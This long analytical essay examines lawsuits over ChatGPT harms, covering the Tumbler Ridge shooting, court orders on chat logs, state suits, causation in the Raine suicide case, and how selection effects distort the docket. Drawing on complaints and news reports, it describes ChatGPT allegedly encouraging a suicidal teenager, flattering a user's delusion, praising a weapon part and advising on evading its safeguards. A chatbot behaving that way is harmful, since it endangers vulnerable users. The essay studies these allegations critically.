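| OpenAI did not know about the second account before the shooting | OpenAI's public statements | The families say it failed to act when she opened one |

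Good evidence supports the claim that OpenAI discussed calling the police. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that employees had debated it, and OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral. Altman wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His letter isn't sworn testimony, but the plaintiffs can generally use it against him and the company. He does not say in it who decided against alerting the police, or why.

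The claim about Lehane has much weaker support. Rushlow's lawyers make it only on information and belief, and they have not sued Lehane. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. This denial is specific enough that a single email could disprove it. But in the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not deny that the investigators had recommended calling the police.

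Former employees can't settle the question either. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR he was unsurprised that the company hadn't contacted the authorities, and he blamed "incompetence and greed". Marple may accurately describe how the team worked in 2024, but he has not claimed to have seen the June 2025 decision.

Discovery could answer most of this. The reviewers' notes should show what they recommended, and the messages that followed should show who replied. OpenAI would have grounds to withhold some of these records, since the law protects confidential requests for legal advice and Kwon says the legal department helps set the standards for these referrals. Judges are reluctant to let plaintiffs question a company's top executives who lack firsthand knowledge, so Altman's lawyers could resist a deposition if he only heard about the decision later.

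The plaintiffs should also ask for the other cases the team reviewed that summer. The refusal would be hard to explain if staff recommended calling the police about three accounts and management refused only this one. It would look more like a difficult judgment that went terribly wrong if staff made 500 such recommendations, mostly about people who never hurt anyone.

### The order to unseal the shooter's chats

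Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said on 21 September that OpenAI had refused to share Van Rootselaar's chat history with the provincial government. She was announcing that the province was suing too (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The logs later entered the court file under seal.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the court to make the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations public on 8 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Altman had asked her to keep all of them secret. They cited British Columbia's privacy law and the police investigation, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. Corley called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because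 the press had already published many of the messages. She allowed only narrow redactions, and conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now.

The plaintiffs had asked Corley to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because ChatGPT's responses to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems are a central issue in the cases.

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that stops some online services from disclosing what their users write. Corley found that the company had not shown the law applies to ChatGPT. That finding could affect cases other than Tumbler Ridge, because if the law did apply, people such as Suzanne Adams's heirs could find it very hard to get a stranger's or a relative's chats from OpenAI through a civil suit. But Corley did not hold that the law never covers ChatGPT, and OpenAI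 can make a better argument in another case.

The release should let readers check two articles that Mother Jones published in the fall, which reported that ChatGPT praised a weapon part Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on getting around its safeguards. The November article relied on several unnamed sources. The logs will also help readers judge whether the conversations from June 2025 described a real plan, provided the redactions don't remove the most important passages. They won't contain the reviewers' notes or any emails between managers, so the dispute about Lehane will remain unresolved.

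In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in California (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers say that any case over the deaths and injuries belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The argument is reasonable on its face, since the shooting, the victims and most of the witnesses were there. But the decision not to call the police was OpenAI's, and the public may learn less about it if the company wins, because Canadian courts generally give plaintiffs less opportunity to question witnesses before trial.

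### Florida State University and what OpenAI could have known

OpenAI has taken a different position on the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, and a woman who sued OpenAI in federal court says the chatbot encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss, as described by Law360, that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn.

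At this stage the judge can only ask whether the facts alleged would have made the attack foreseeable. Discovery would test those allegations against OpenAI's internal records. If no system ever flagged the gunman's account, OpenAI could truthfully say that nobody there knew about him, and the plaintiff would have to argue that a competent system would have caught him. If a reviewer opened his chats and took no action, the company's argument would be much weaker.

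National Law Review reports eight counts in what is probably the same suit, including an unusual one for negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment means supplying a dangerous thing to a person the supplier knew, or should have known, was likely to misuse it. The standard example is a car owner who lends the keys to a visibly drunk friend. The claim depends heavily on what OpenAI knew about this particular user, so the account records matter more to it than any general safety test.

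The same article's claim that AI companies can no longer win by arguing "we couldn't have known" seems too strong. After the early suits, OpenAI can hardly say it was unaware that some users in crisis might come to harm. But it could know that a few of its hundreds of millions of users will be violent without knowing which ones. OpenAI's argument is weaker in the Tumbler Ridge cases because its staff had looked at the account and banned its owner.

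### What state attorneys general can demand

Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over the university shooting. The state also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning that it could be dangerous. Bond describes the suit as the first by a state against the company.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits on 14 October. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints have large parts of their text in common. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making baseless claims about safety, especially to parents.

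Adam Raine's parents have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death. A state suing under most consumer protection laws has an easier task in one respect, because it only has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that a chat harmed any particular person. Evidence that OpenAI's own tests contradicted its advertising would be central to a state's case.

States also have stronger tools for getting that evidence. In most states, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions under oath before anyone has sued. A family usually has to sue first and wait for discovery. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the state's demand, and what it hands over usually stays confidential unless the state uses it in court. In a criminal investigation, prosecutors can also use subpoenas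 and search warrants.

Such powers can work slowly when a company resists, as British Columbia's privacy commissioner found. The commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its "specific interactions" with Van Rootselaar, and OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the material in September. OpenAI then asked a provincial court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The challenge is awkward for OpenAI because the company is also telling a California judge that lawsuits over the same facts belong in British Columbia.

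Most of the evidence that Bernard and Hendrix describe in the October complaints was already public. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and guardrails that users can easily get around. They use the company's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to argue that OpenAI's agents can act deceptively or break the law. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

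The public material may be enough to show that OpenAI broke a promise, but it is weaker evidence of what its managers believed when they called ChatGPT safe. The states also rely on whistleblowers and other internal critics, who are better placed to know. The most useful accounts would come from people who saw a particular decision and will testify about it. Counting Florida's suit, judges in nine states may now have to decide what OpenAI must hand over, and they could easily disagree.

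### The sample of 20 million chats

The largest known disclosure of ChatGPT conversations is the set of 20 million de-identified chats that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers suing it over copyright. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The New York Times and the other papers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI has described the chats as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024.

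The harm suits have no comparable random sample. Every log in them is there because something went badly wrong, so even a complete log can't show how often ChatGPT behaves that way. A random sample can be used to estimate this. If one chat in every 2,000 mentions suicidal thoughts, the sample would contain about 10,000 such chats. If reviewers found a harmful reply in 100 of them, the estimated rate would be 1%, and chance alone would rarely move that estimate by more than 0.2 percentage points. Reviewers could also count how often ChatGPT suggested getting help, and compare chats from before and after GPT-4o's release in May 2024.

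The sample would still miss a good deal. It ends before the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew, and before the worst messages in the Raine, Shamblin and Brooks cases. The chats are separate and have no account names, so it is hard to follow one person over several months, which is when the plaintiffs say the damage happens. A chat also rarely shows what happened to the user afterward.

The public can't study the chats because they are under a protective order. The newspapers' side can use them for the copyright case but can't publish them or pass them to the Raines' lawyers. These limits are reasonable because millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute wrote the messages, and removing names does not remove every detail that could identify someone.

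Some statistics from the sample may still become public in the copyright case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright suits, reported in March that the parties had asked to finish their summary judgment filings by 6 November. Any figures in those filings would probably be about copied news articles, because the newspapers have no reason to count replies about suicide.

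A federal ruling in a copyright case does not bind Schulman in San Francisco, so The Criterion AI, another blog, goes too far in arguing that chatbot outputs are now "fair game in discovery" in product liability cases too. But the plaintiffs there could ask Schulman for their own sample, and Wang's order gives them a useful precedent on privacy. They should ask for chats from the first half of 2025, with a random code replacing each user's name so that reviewers can follow the same person across chats.

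## Whether a chat log can show what caused a death

Adam Raine's parents claim that ChatGPT behaved badly toward their son and that its behavior caused his death. Public debate often treats these as one claim. A complete chat log can largely settle the first, but it is much weaker evidence for the second because it can't show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had replied differently.

Before any of the lawsuits, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) wrote in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that AI models had "already encouraged people to commit self-harm". A few pages later, citing the same news story, they wrote only that a chatbot "may have convinced" someone to do it. Anyone with the transcript can check whether a chatbot encouraged a person, but the transcript alone can't establish whether it convinced him, because that depends on what he was thinking.

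### Judging a reply without knowing its effect

OpenAI's own rules provide a standard for judging the first claim. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) published two months before Adam died states that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". It gives the example of a user who asks about ways to die, and marks as correct a reply that refuses sympathetically and includes a crisis line. It also tells the model not to normalize harmful behavior.

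If the Raines quote the log accurately, ChatGPT broke those rules when it told Adam that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write to them. It would have broken them even if Adam had lived. So a researcher who studies how chatbots behave can use that exchange even if a jury later decides that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

Knowing the outcome can also distort how people read a log. The chatbot's last reply to Sewell Setzer is hard to read now without thinking of his death. A fairer test would mix such conversations with others that ended harmlessly and ask clinicians to rate the replies without telling them how each conversation ended.

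### What the law means by cause

A Minnesota law journal article, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case. Courts use several tests for causation.

Under the simplest test of causation, but-for cause, an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the chatbot praised Martin's plan to die, and he died that night. If he would probably have died that night even after a good reply, the praise was not a but-for cause. His sister has to show only that the reply more likely than not made the difference, but she also has to say what the chatbot should have written instead, because a flat refusal, a crisis line number and a message to her might each have had a different effect.

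California juries usually hear a different phrase, "substantial factor", which means something that contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so Martin's lost job, his untreated depression and the chatbot could all qualify. But conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, meaning a later, independent choice that ends the responsibility of whoever acted carelessly before it. They make exceptions, such as when a jail or hospital had custody of the person. In *Tate v. Canonica*, a California appeals court said in 1960 that a careless defendant could be liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the court said, the distress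 only had to be a substantial factor in the suicide.

The Raines' lawyers may have had that difference in mind when they amended the complaint in October 2025. In a press summary of *Raine v. OpenAI*, they said the new evidence changed their theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". But they describe an intention to keep people using ChatGPT, not to distress them. The claims in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* are still mainly for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

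The family has a better response to the argument that the suicide was an intervening act. Suicide safeguards exist to prevent suicide, so it would be odd to excuse their failure because a suicide occurred. No court appears to have decided this point in a ChatGPT case.

### How many deaths coincidence would produce

Many people use ChatGPT, and some of them would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. Finding ChatGPT on the phone of someone who died by suicide therefore doesn't by itself show that it contributed to the death, though the connection can seem obvious.

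According to the plaintiffs' petition in the San Francisco Superior Court file, OpenAI claimed 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives the official 2024 count as 48,824 deaths, or 14.4 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 9,750 of 67.7 million people would die by suicide in a year, or about 187 a week. That is one in five suicides in the country. Since a weekly user is someone who opened ChatGPT in the past seven days, all of these people would have used it in the last week of their lives.

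The calculation assumes that the user count is right, that it stays steady for a year, and that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else. The last assumption is the weakest, because the result depends on who uses ChatGPT. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* reports that the rate is nearly four times higher for men than for women, and highest at ages 80 and over. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives a slightly lower national rate, 13.7, adjusted for the population's age. Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%* gives 15.2 for people aged 15 to 34. The table shows how much the result changes.

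| Assumption about ChatGPT's users | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year with no effect from ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same rate as the whole population | 14.4 | 9,750 |
| Age-adjusted national rate | 13.7 | 9,270 |
| Same rate as people aged 15 to 34 | 15.2 | 10,290 |
| 60% male, at the national rates for each sex | 16.2 | 10,970 |
| All female | 5.7 | 3,860 |

Even the unrealistic last row gives thousands of deaths a year, while the San Francisco proceeding has only about 33 cases, and living users brought some of those. So a person's use of ChatGPT shortly before dying is very weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the death.

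None of this shows that ChatGPT is safe. If it raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 100 more Americans would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase in the national statistics. Suicides fell by about 500 between 2023 and 2024, and experts told Newsday that it was hard to know exactly why. If ChatGPT prevented 100 deaths a year, the decrease would be just as hard to detect.

The same arithmetic applies to a number that the Raines treat as an admission. Edelson PC quotes Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died, and concludes that the company agrees it "faces an epidemic". But the petition puts ChatGPT's worldwide audience at 700 million, roughly 9% of humanity, and the World Health Organization estimates more than 720,000 suicides a year. At that rate, about 1,200 of ChatGPT's weekly users would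 die by suicide each week even if ChatGPT had no effect. Altman's estimate is not far above that, so it reflects the size of ChatGPT's audience more than any effect ChatGPT had on its users.

### What the content of a log can add

The messages can be much better evidence than the fact that a person used a chatbot, especially if they show him wavering and a reply that pushed him toward one choice.

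Adam's log contains some evidence about timing. According to the amended complaint, he had told ChatGPT that he planned to wait until August, but he died on 11 April. In the hours before his death, ChatGPT had helped him obtain alcohol and answered questions about his preparations. The law treats hastening a death as causing it, so his parents don't have to prove that he would have lived to old age. If he would otherwise have waited until August, his family would have had almost four more months to notice and get him help.

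OpenAI can respond that the August date was never firm. Adam had already told ChatGPT about four attempts, and any of them could have killed him. His parents would answer that ChatGPT had been discussing methods with him since January, so those attempts don't show what he would have done without it.

Other parts of the case depend on what people outside the chat would have done. The log shows that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign for someone to find, but not whether anyone would have found it in time. The claim that OpenAI failed to warn parents also depends on what Matthew and Maria Raine would have done with a warning. They can testify about that, and a jury would probably believe they would have acted.

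A chat log is better at showing what caused a false belief than what caused a death. Allan Brooks's theory grew over three weeks of ChatGPT's replies, and he began to give it up after Gemini rejected it. Doctors reason in a similar way when they stop a suspected drug to see whether a rash fades. Brooks may already have been vulnerable to such a belief, but the log records much more of the process than it could in a case of suicide.

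### The February 2025 rule change

The Raines' amended complaint tries to prove cause with a comparison over time. They say OpenAI weakened its written rules on suicide twice, in May 2024 and on 12 February 2025, and that Adam's use then "skyrocketed". The press summary has the most striking figures:

| Month in 2025 | Chats a day | Share containing self-harm language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
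| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

The figure for February, the month of the change, is missing. With only one figure from before the change, nobody can tell whether the share jumped after 12 February or had already been rising.

Other parts of the complaint suggest that it was already rising before the February change. Adam told ChatGPT in December 2024 that the possibility of suicide calmed him, and the lawyers date the first discussions of methods to January. The change can't have caused ChatGPT's replies in those earlier conversations.

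It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Seventeen percent of 300 is about 50 messages a day, or 350 a week, but the same lawyers say OpenAI's classifier flagged just over 20 messages a week by April. The percentages may be based on a broad list of words, or may count ChatGPT's replies as well as Adam's messages.

OpenAI's rules changed less than the lawyers suggest. In February, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of "disallowed content" to a section on risky situations. The ban on encouraging self-harm remained, and the amended complaint quotes it, although the press summary says the ban was downgraded to an instruction to take care. The instruction that the Raines criticize most, never to "change or quit the conversation", dates in substance from May 2024, before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly.

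The lawyers also read the original rule too broadly when they say that from 2022 ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide. The text they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which would not obviously include a teenager saying that he feels hopeless.

A company can change its written rules for a model without changing the model itself. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) describes the Model Spec as defining how the company wants its models to behave. When the first version came out in May 2024, OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024) stated that the company had "not yet" used it in that form, although parts came from documents it had used in training. The amended complaint describes ChatGPT as "reprogrammed" on the day a document appeared, but only OpenAI's training records could confirm that the model changed that day.

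Several other things could explain the rise:

- Adam's illness may have been getting worse on its own, which would have given him more reason to write to ChatGPT. In that case the distress drove the use.
- He had told ChatGPT in the fall that his grandmother and his dog had recently died.
- He was paying for a subscription from at least January, and paying users can send more messages.
- ChatGPT's memory had more about him to draw on each month. This explanation would still blame the design, but not the February change.

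Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME the allegation that OpenAI had relaxed safeguards that "would have prevented" such conversations. To test that, someone could send the same messages to the versions of GPT-4o from before and after 12 February and compare how often each refused. OpenAI could also check whether harmful replies became more common across many accounts that week. Both methods would measure ChatGPT's behavior directly, whereas the press summary is an inference from one distressed teenager's conversations.

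I think the Raines would have a stronger case without the February argument. If ChatGPT's replies broke a rule that was still in force, the Raines can say that the product failed to meet OpenAI's own standard, and they don't need to prove that the rules got worse.

### Prior risk and the vulnerable user

OpenAI argues that Adam's risk factors went back years and that the full chat log shows ChatGPT was not to blame (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI said publicly that its answer to the lawsuit included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances".

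Those facts matter, but the company overstates what they show. If a log can't prove that ChatGPT caused a death, it also can't rule that out. By his own account, Adam had been suicidal for roughly five years, since he was about 11, and he died seven months after he began using ChatGPT regularly. That timing slightly supports his parents' case, but it is weak evidence because suicide also becomes much more common between the ages of 11 and 16.

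The Raines reply, through Edelson PC, that OpenAI should have expected vulnerable users, especially minors, to become dependent on GPT-4o and turn to it in a crisis. This is hard to dispute, since one of the sample users in OpenAI's rules says he might kill himself. OpenAI's defense in the Florida State University case, that it could not have known, would be much less convincing here.

Foreseeability helps to show that OpenAI owed Adam care, and that it can't escape responsibility just because he was unusually fragile. But it doesn't answer the company's argument that it didn't cause the harm at all. A driver who hits someone with brittle bones has to pay for all the fractures, even if a healthier person would only have been bruised, but the driver still has to have caused the fractures.

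Prior risk can defeat a claim even when a chatbot is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people have the same history as Martin. Without a chatbot, 10 of them would die within a year. With a chatbot that encourages them, those 10 still die, and so do five others. The chatbot has raised the risk by half and killed five people. But if we pick one of the 15 at random, the chance that the chatbot caused that death is only one in three, so a jury that knew nothing else would have to find for the company. Statistics alone would put the chance above 50% only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk.

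A log can change those odds for a particular person. One in three may be far too low if Martin wrote that he was about to phone his sister and the chatbot talked him out of it, or too high if he had made a firm decision before he opened the app. For the same reason, the reported lack of earlier distress in Mathias Habib's case would matter a great deal if it held up.

### Controlled studies of chatbot use

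Researchers have to compare groups of users to learn whether chatbots raise the risk for people in general. OpenAI and MIT ran the best-known experiment of this kind, described in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025).

The researchers recruited 981 people online to use ChatGPT for four weeks and paid them $100 each. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person to have personal conversations, do non-personal tasks or use the chatbot however they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They registered their questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterward.

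People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. The researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so this finding supports the plaintiffs less than it appears to. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more, and the researchers note that loneliness can be both a cause and an effect of heavy internet use.

The differences between the assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and they were small and mixed. People assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less dependent. The lower dependence doesn't fit the simple idea that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence. Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have been better off without it.

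*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), a smaller study, does include a comparison with ordinary habits. Researchers followed 149 people for five weeks, encouraging 89 of them to use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations while the other 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Among those 89, measured attachment to AI rose by about 33 percentage points. This supports the plaintiffs' claim that attachment can form quickly, but attachment is not an injury, and many users would describe it as a benefit.

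Neither study could have measured an effect on suicide. At the national rate, the chance of at least one suicide among 981 people in four weeks is about 1%. Researchers would need about 900,000 participants to expect ten suicides in that time, and no ethics board would let them assign anyone to a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

A company introducing a new response to suicidal messages could first give it to a random half of accounts, then compare how many people in each half contacted a crisis line or told someone they trusted. That would show whether a chatbot's replies change what people in danger do next, which a single chat log can't show.

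## How harms are filtered before they reach a court

The chatbot users whose cases reach court are a small and unusual group. They came to serious harm, and they or their families managed to sue. Several things have to happen before a harm becomes a lawsuit, and each removes some kinds of cases more than others. Court records are therefore distorted by a selection effect, because the cases that reach court differ systematically from those that don't.

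### From a harm to a lawsuit

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) splits the early life of a dispute into three steps. Naming means recognizing that an experience was harmful, blaming means holding somebody responsible for it, and claiming means asking them to put it right. Only a small fraction of harmful experiences get through all three steps, and most drop out early. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation expected to have trouble breathing after ten years, and they made no claims until they began to think of it as a disease. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* reports on a review of 572 later articles that use or cite this framework. The review found many more sorting mechanisms, including the influence of the people an injured person talks to.

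Chatbot harms face an extra obstacle to reaching court, because without a readable log there is usually little to show a lawyer. Martin's sister could read his chats because she could open his laptop. If he had deleted them, or if they had been on a phone she couldn't unlock, she might never have learned what the chatbot wrote. Lost chats are even harder to recover when the model runs on the user's own computer, because no company keeps a second copy.

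Police can sometimes get logs that relatives can't. The Florida Attorney General's Office opened its criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of the Florida State University shooting. Logs connected to violent crimes are therefore more likely to surface than logs connected to mental breakdowns that nobody investigates.

Somebody then has to read the log and blame the chatbot. This removes many users who live alone or have lost touch with their families, as well as users who still believe what the chatbot told them. If Gemini had agreed with ChatGPT about Allan Brooks's mathematics, he might still be writing to security agencies, and he would not be a plaintiff. Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain about it. For example, a man who quit a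 good job on a chatbot's flattering advice may blame himself rather than the chatbot.

Mild harms spread over many people are mostly filtered out at this stage. A chatbot could make a million users slightly lonelier without causing a single lawsuit, because none of them would notice a change large enough to blame on the chatbot.

Next, a lawyer has to take the case. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, so they turn down cases that are likely to cost them more than they earn. Suppose preparing Martin's case costs his sister's lawyer $500,000, the chance of winning is one in four, and the fee is a third of the damages. To break even on average, the lawyer needs damages of at least $6 million. Damages for a death might be that high, but damages for three weeks of lost work would not.

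Lawyers also turn down cases against defendants who can't pay. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) counted 13 U.S. product-liability suits in early November 2025, five against Character.AI and Google and eight against OpenAI. None was against a small developer or the publisher of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That may be partly because those models have fewer users, but a bad reply from a free model whose maker has no money would be very unlikely to reach a court anyway.

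A person's country also affects whether a harm reaches court, though some foreign cases do reach American courts. Brooks is Canadian and Mathias Habib was Lebanese. The Law360 report *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a California suit by the parents of a Chinese national. These plaintiffs found American lawyers and could sue OpenAI in its home state. Other families abroad may not know they can do this, and their own courts may award lower damages or make the loser pay the winner's legal costs.

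Even a case with a willing lawyer may stay out of public view. Many consumer contracts require arbitration, a private hearing before someone other than a judge, which usually leaves no public record. This requirement mainly affects living adults who accepted the contract themselves, since a child can often escape such a contract and a person who never used the product generally didn't agree to one. Brooks and other living users have still filed in court, but arbitration could keep out some of the people best able to explain how they understood a chatbot's messages. A company can also settle before anyone files, and the public may then never hear of the complaint.

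The table uses invented numbers to illustrate these steps for two groups of users who suffered serious harm, one with harmful replies in their logs and one without.

| What has to happen | Cases this mainly removes | Pass rate with harmful replies | Pass rate without harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The log survives and someone can open it | Deleted chats, locked phones, models run at home | 50% | 50% |
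| Someone reads it and blames the chatbot | Users with no close family, mild or gradual harms | 40% | 4% |
| A lawyer takes the case | Small losses, small developers, countries without such suits | 20% | 2% |
| The dispute reaches a public court | Users bound to arbitrate, early settlements | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | | 2% | 0.02% |

In this example, a log with harmful replies is 100 times as likely to reach a court as a log without them. Martin's sister, for instance, would be unlikely to call a lawyer if every reply she found had told him to see a doctor. Harmful logs are therefore heavily overrepresented among those that reach a court, even though 98 percent of them never do.

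### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims in New York

Nobody has measured these pass rates for chatbots, but researchers have measured them for medical injuries. As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of 31,429 randomly sampled patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984 with statewide data on malpractice claims. Reviewers had separately read the records to judge which patients had been injured by negligent treatment.

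They found 280 such patients, and only eight of them had filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated the rate at 1.53%, or about one in 65. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few claims, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 3.2%.

Comparing only the total numbers of injuries and claims would have greatly overstated the share of negligently injured patients who made claims. The researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries across the state, compared with 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. If all the claims had come from negligent injuries, 13% of those patients would have claimed. The matched records gave a much lower figure because most of the claims came from patients whose treatment the reviewers had not judged negligent.

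Nearly all of the negligence led to no claim, and most claims were about something other than negligent injury. If 1.53% of the 27,179 injured patients claimed, they filed about 416 of the 3,570 claims, or 12%. At the top of the confidence interval, that share would be about 24%.

The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* uses the same data to criticize malpractice suits. According to the article, reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims arising from the records, and evidence that malpractice had caused an injury in only nine. The Doctors Company sells malpractice insurance, which gives it an interest in making claims look unfounded. The reviewers also relied on records written by doctors and nurses, so they may have missed negligence that nobody wrote down.

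I expect chatbot suits to match bad behavior better than those malpractice claims did, because a lawyer can read the chatbot's exact words before filing, while a patient often has to guess what happened in an operating room. But the other half of the finding probably applies to chatbots too, since most people harmed by a chatbot would have at least as much trouble recognizing the harm as a patient with a surgical injury.

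The New York researchers could measure how often harms led to claims because they started with a random sample of patients and only then looked for claims. A similar study of chatbots would have to start with a random sample of conversations, have reviewers rate the replies, and then check which conversations led to lawsuits.

### Which suits go to trial

Selection continues after a suit is filed. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the disputes courts decide are neither random nor representative. Klerman and Lee (2025) write in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that later research has strongly supported this.

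In Priest and Klein's model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning. The case goes to trial if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than a threshold. That threshold is the two sides' combined extra cost of going to trial instead of settling, divided by the damages at stake.

Suppose Martin's sister would win $10 million, and a trial would cost the two sides $2 million more in total than a settlement. They would then go to trial if her estimate of her chances were more than 20 percentage points higher than the company's. If she says 70% and the company says 40%, the gap is 30 points and they go to trial. If the log is so bad that both sides put her chances at 90%, they settle, and the worst log produces no verdict. Any settlement between roughly $8 million and $10 million would suit them both, assuming they split the costs evenly.

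The model predicts that close cases are the most likely to go to trial, because in those cases a small disagreement about the facts has the largest effect on each side's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning. Klerman and Lee compare two cases in which the sides disagree equally about how careless the defendant was. The disagreement moves their estimates 34 percentage points apart in a case near the legal borderline, but only about 2 points apart in a case the plaintiff is very likely to lose.

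Priest and Klein are better known for predicting that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions. The evidence for this prediction is modest, and most other models don't support it. They also predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half if the defendant had more to lose, which later studies have partly confirmed. OpenAI probably has more to lose than any one family, since a defeat would encourage dozens of other plaintiffs. It could try to settle its most dangerous cases and fight the ones it expects to win, so a run of early victories would be weak evidence of how ChatGPT usually behaves.

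The Character.AI settlements ended five cases before any jury heard them. We can't tell whether those were the strongest cases, since Character.AI may have settled because it couldn't afford to keep fighting.

### Why the docket can't show how common a behavior is

The effect of all these filters fits in one formula. Let p be the share of crisis conversations, meaning conversations with a user in danger, in which a chatbot behaves in a certain way, such as encouraging suicide. Let r be how many times likelier a suit becomes when it does. The behavior's share of the docket is then:

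pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If there are a million crisis conversations and p is 1%, 10,000 of them contain the behavior. If one in 500 of those leads to a suit, they produce 20 suits. If r is 100, one in 50,000 of the other 990,000 conversations leads to a suit, producing another 19.8 suits. The behavior occurs in 1% of the conversations but about half of the suits.

The table gives the behavior's share of the docket for other values.

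| How common the behavior is (p) | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 | r = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

If about half the cases on a docket show the behavior, the chatbot could behave this way in half of all crisis conversations or in a thousandth of them. Reading more complaints would give a more precise estimate of the docket share, but p would still be unknown because the formula has two unknowns and the docket supplies only one number.

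For the behavior in these lawsuits, r is probably very large. A suit that blames a chatbot for a death more or less requires a log in which the chatbot did something wrong, so nearly every complaint will describe bad behavior whatever p is.

A large r can reflect real danger as well as distortion. If encouragement doubles the risk of death, and a log containing it is 50 times as likely to lead to a suit once someone has died, r is 100. The doubling is the danger that the plaintiffs are trying to prove, while the factor of 50 comes from relatives and lawyers deciding whether to sue. The docket doesn't show how large each factor is.

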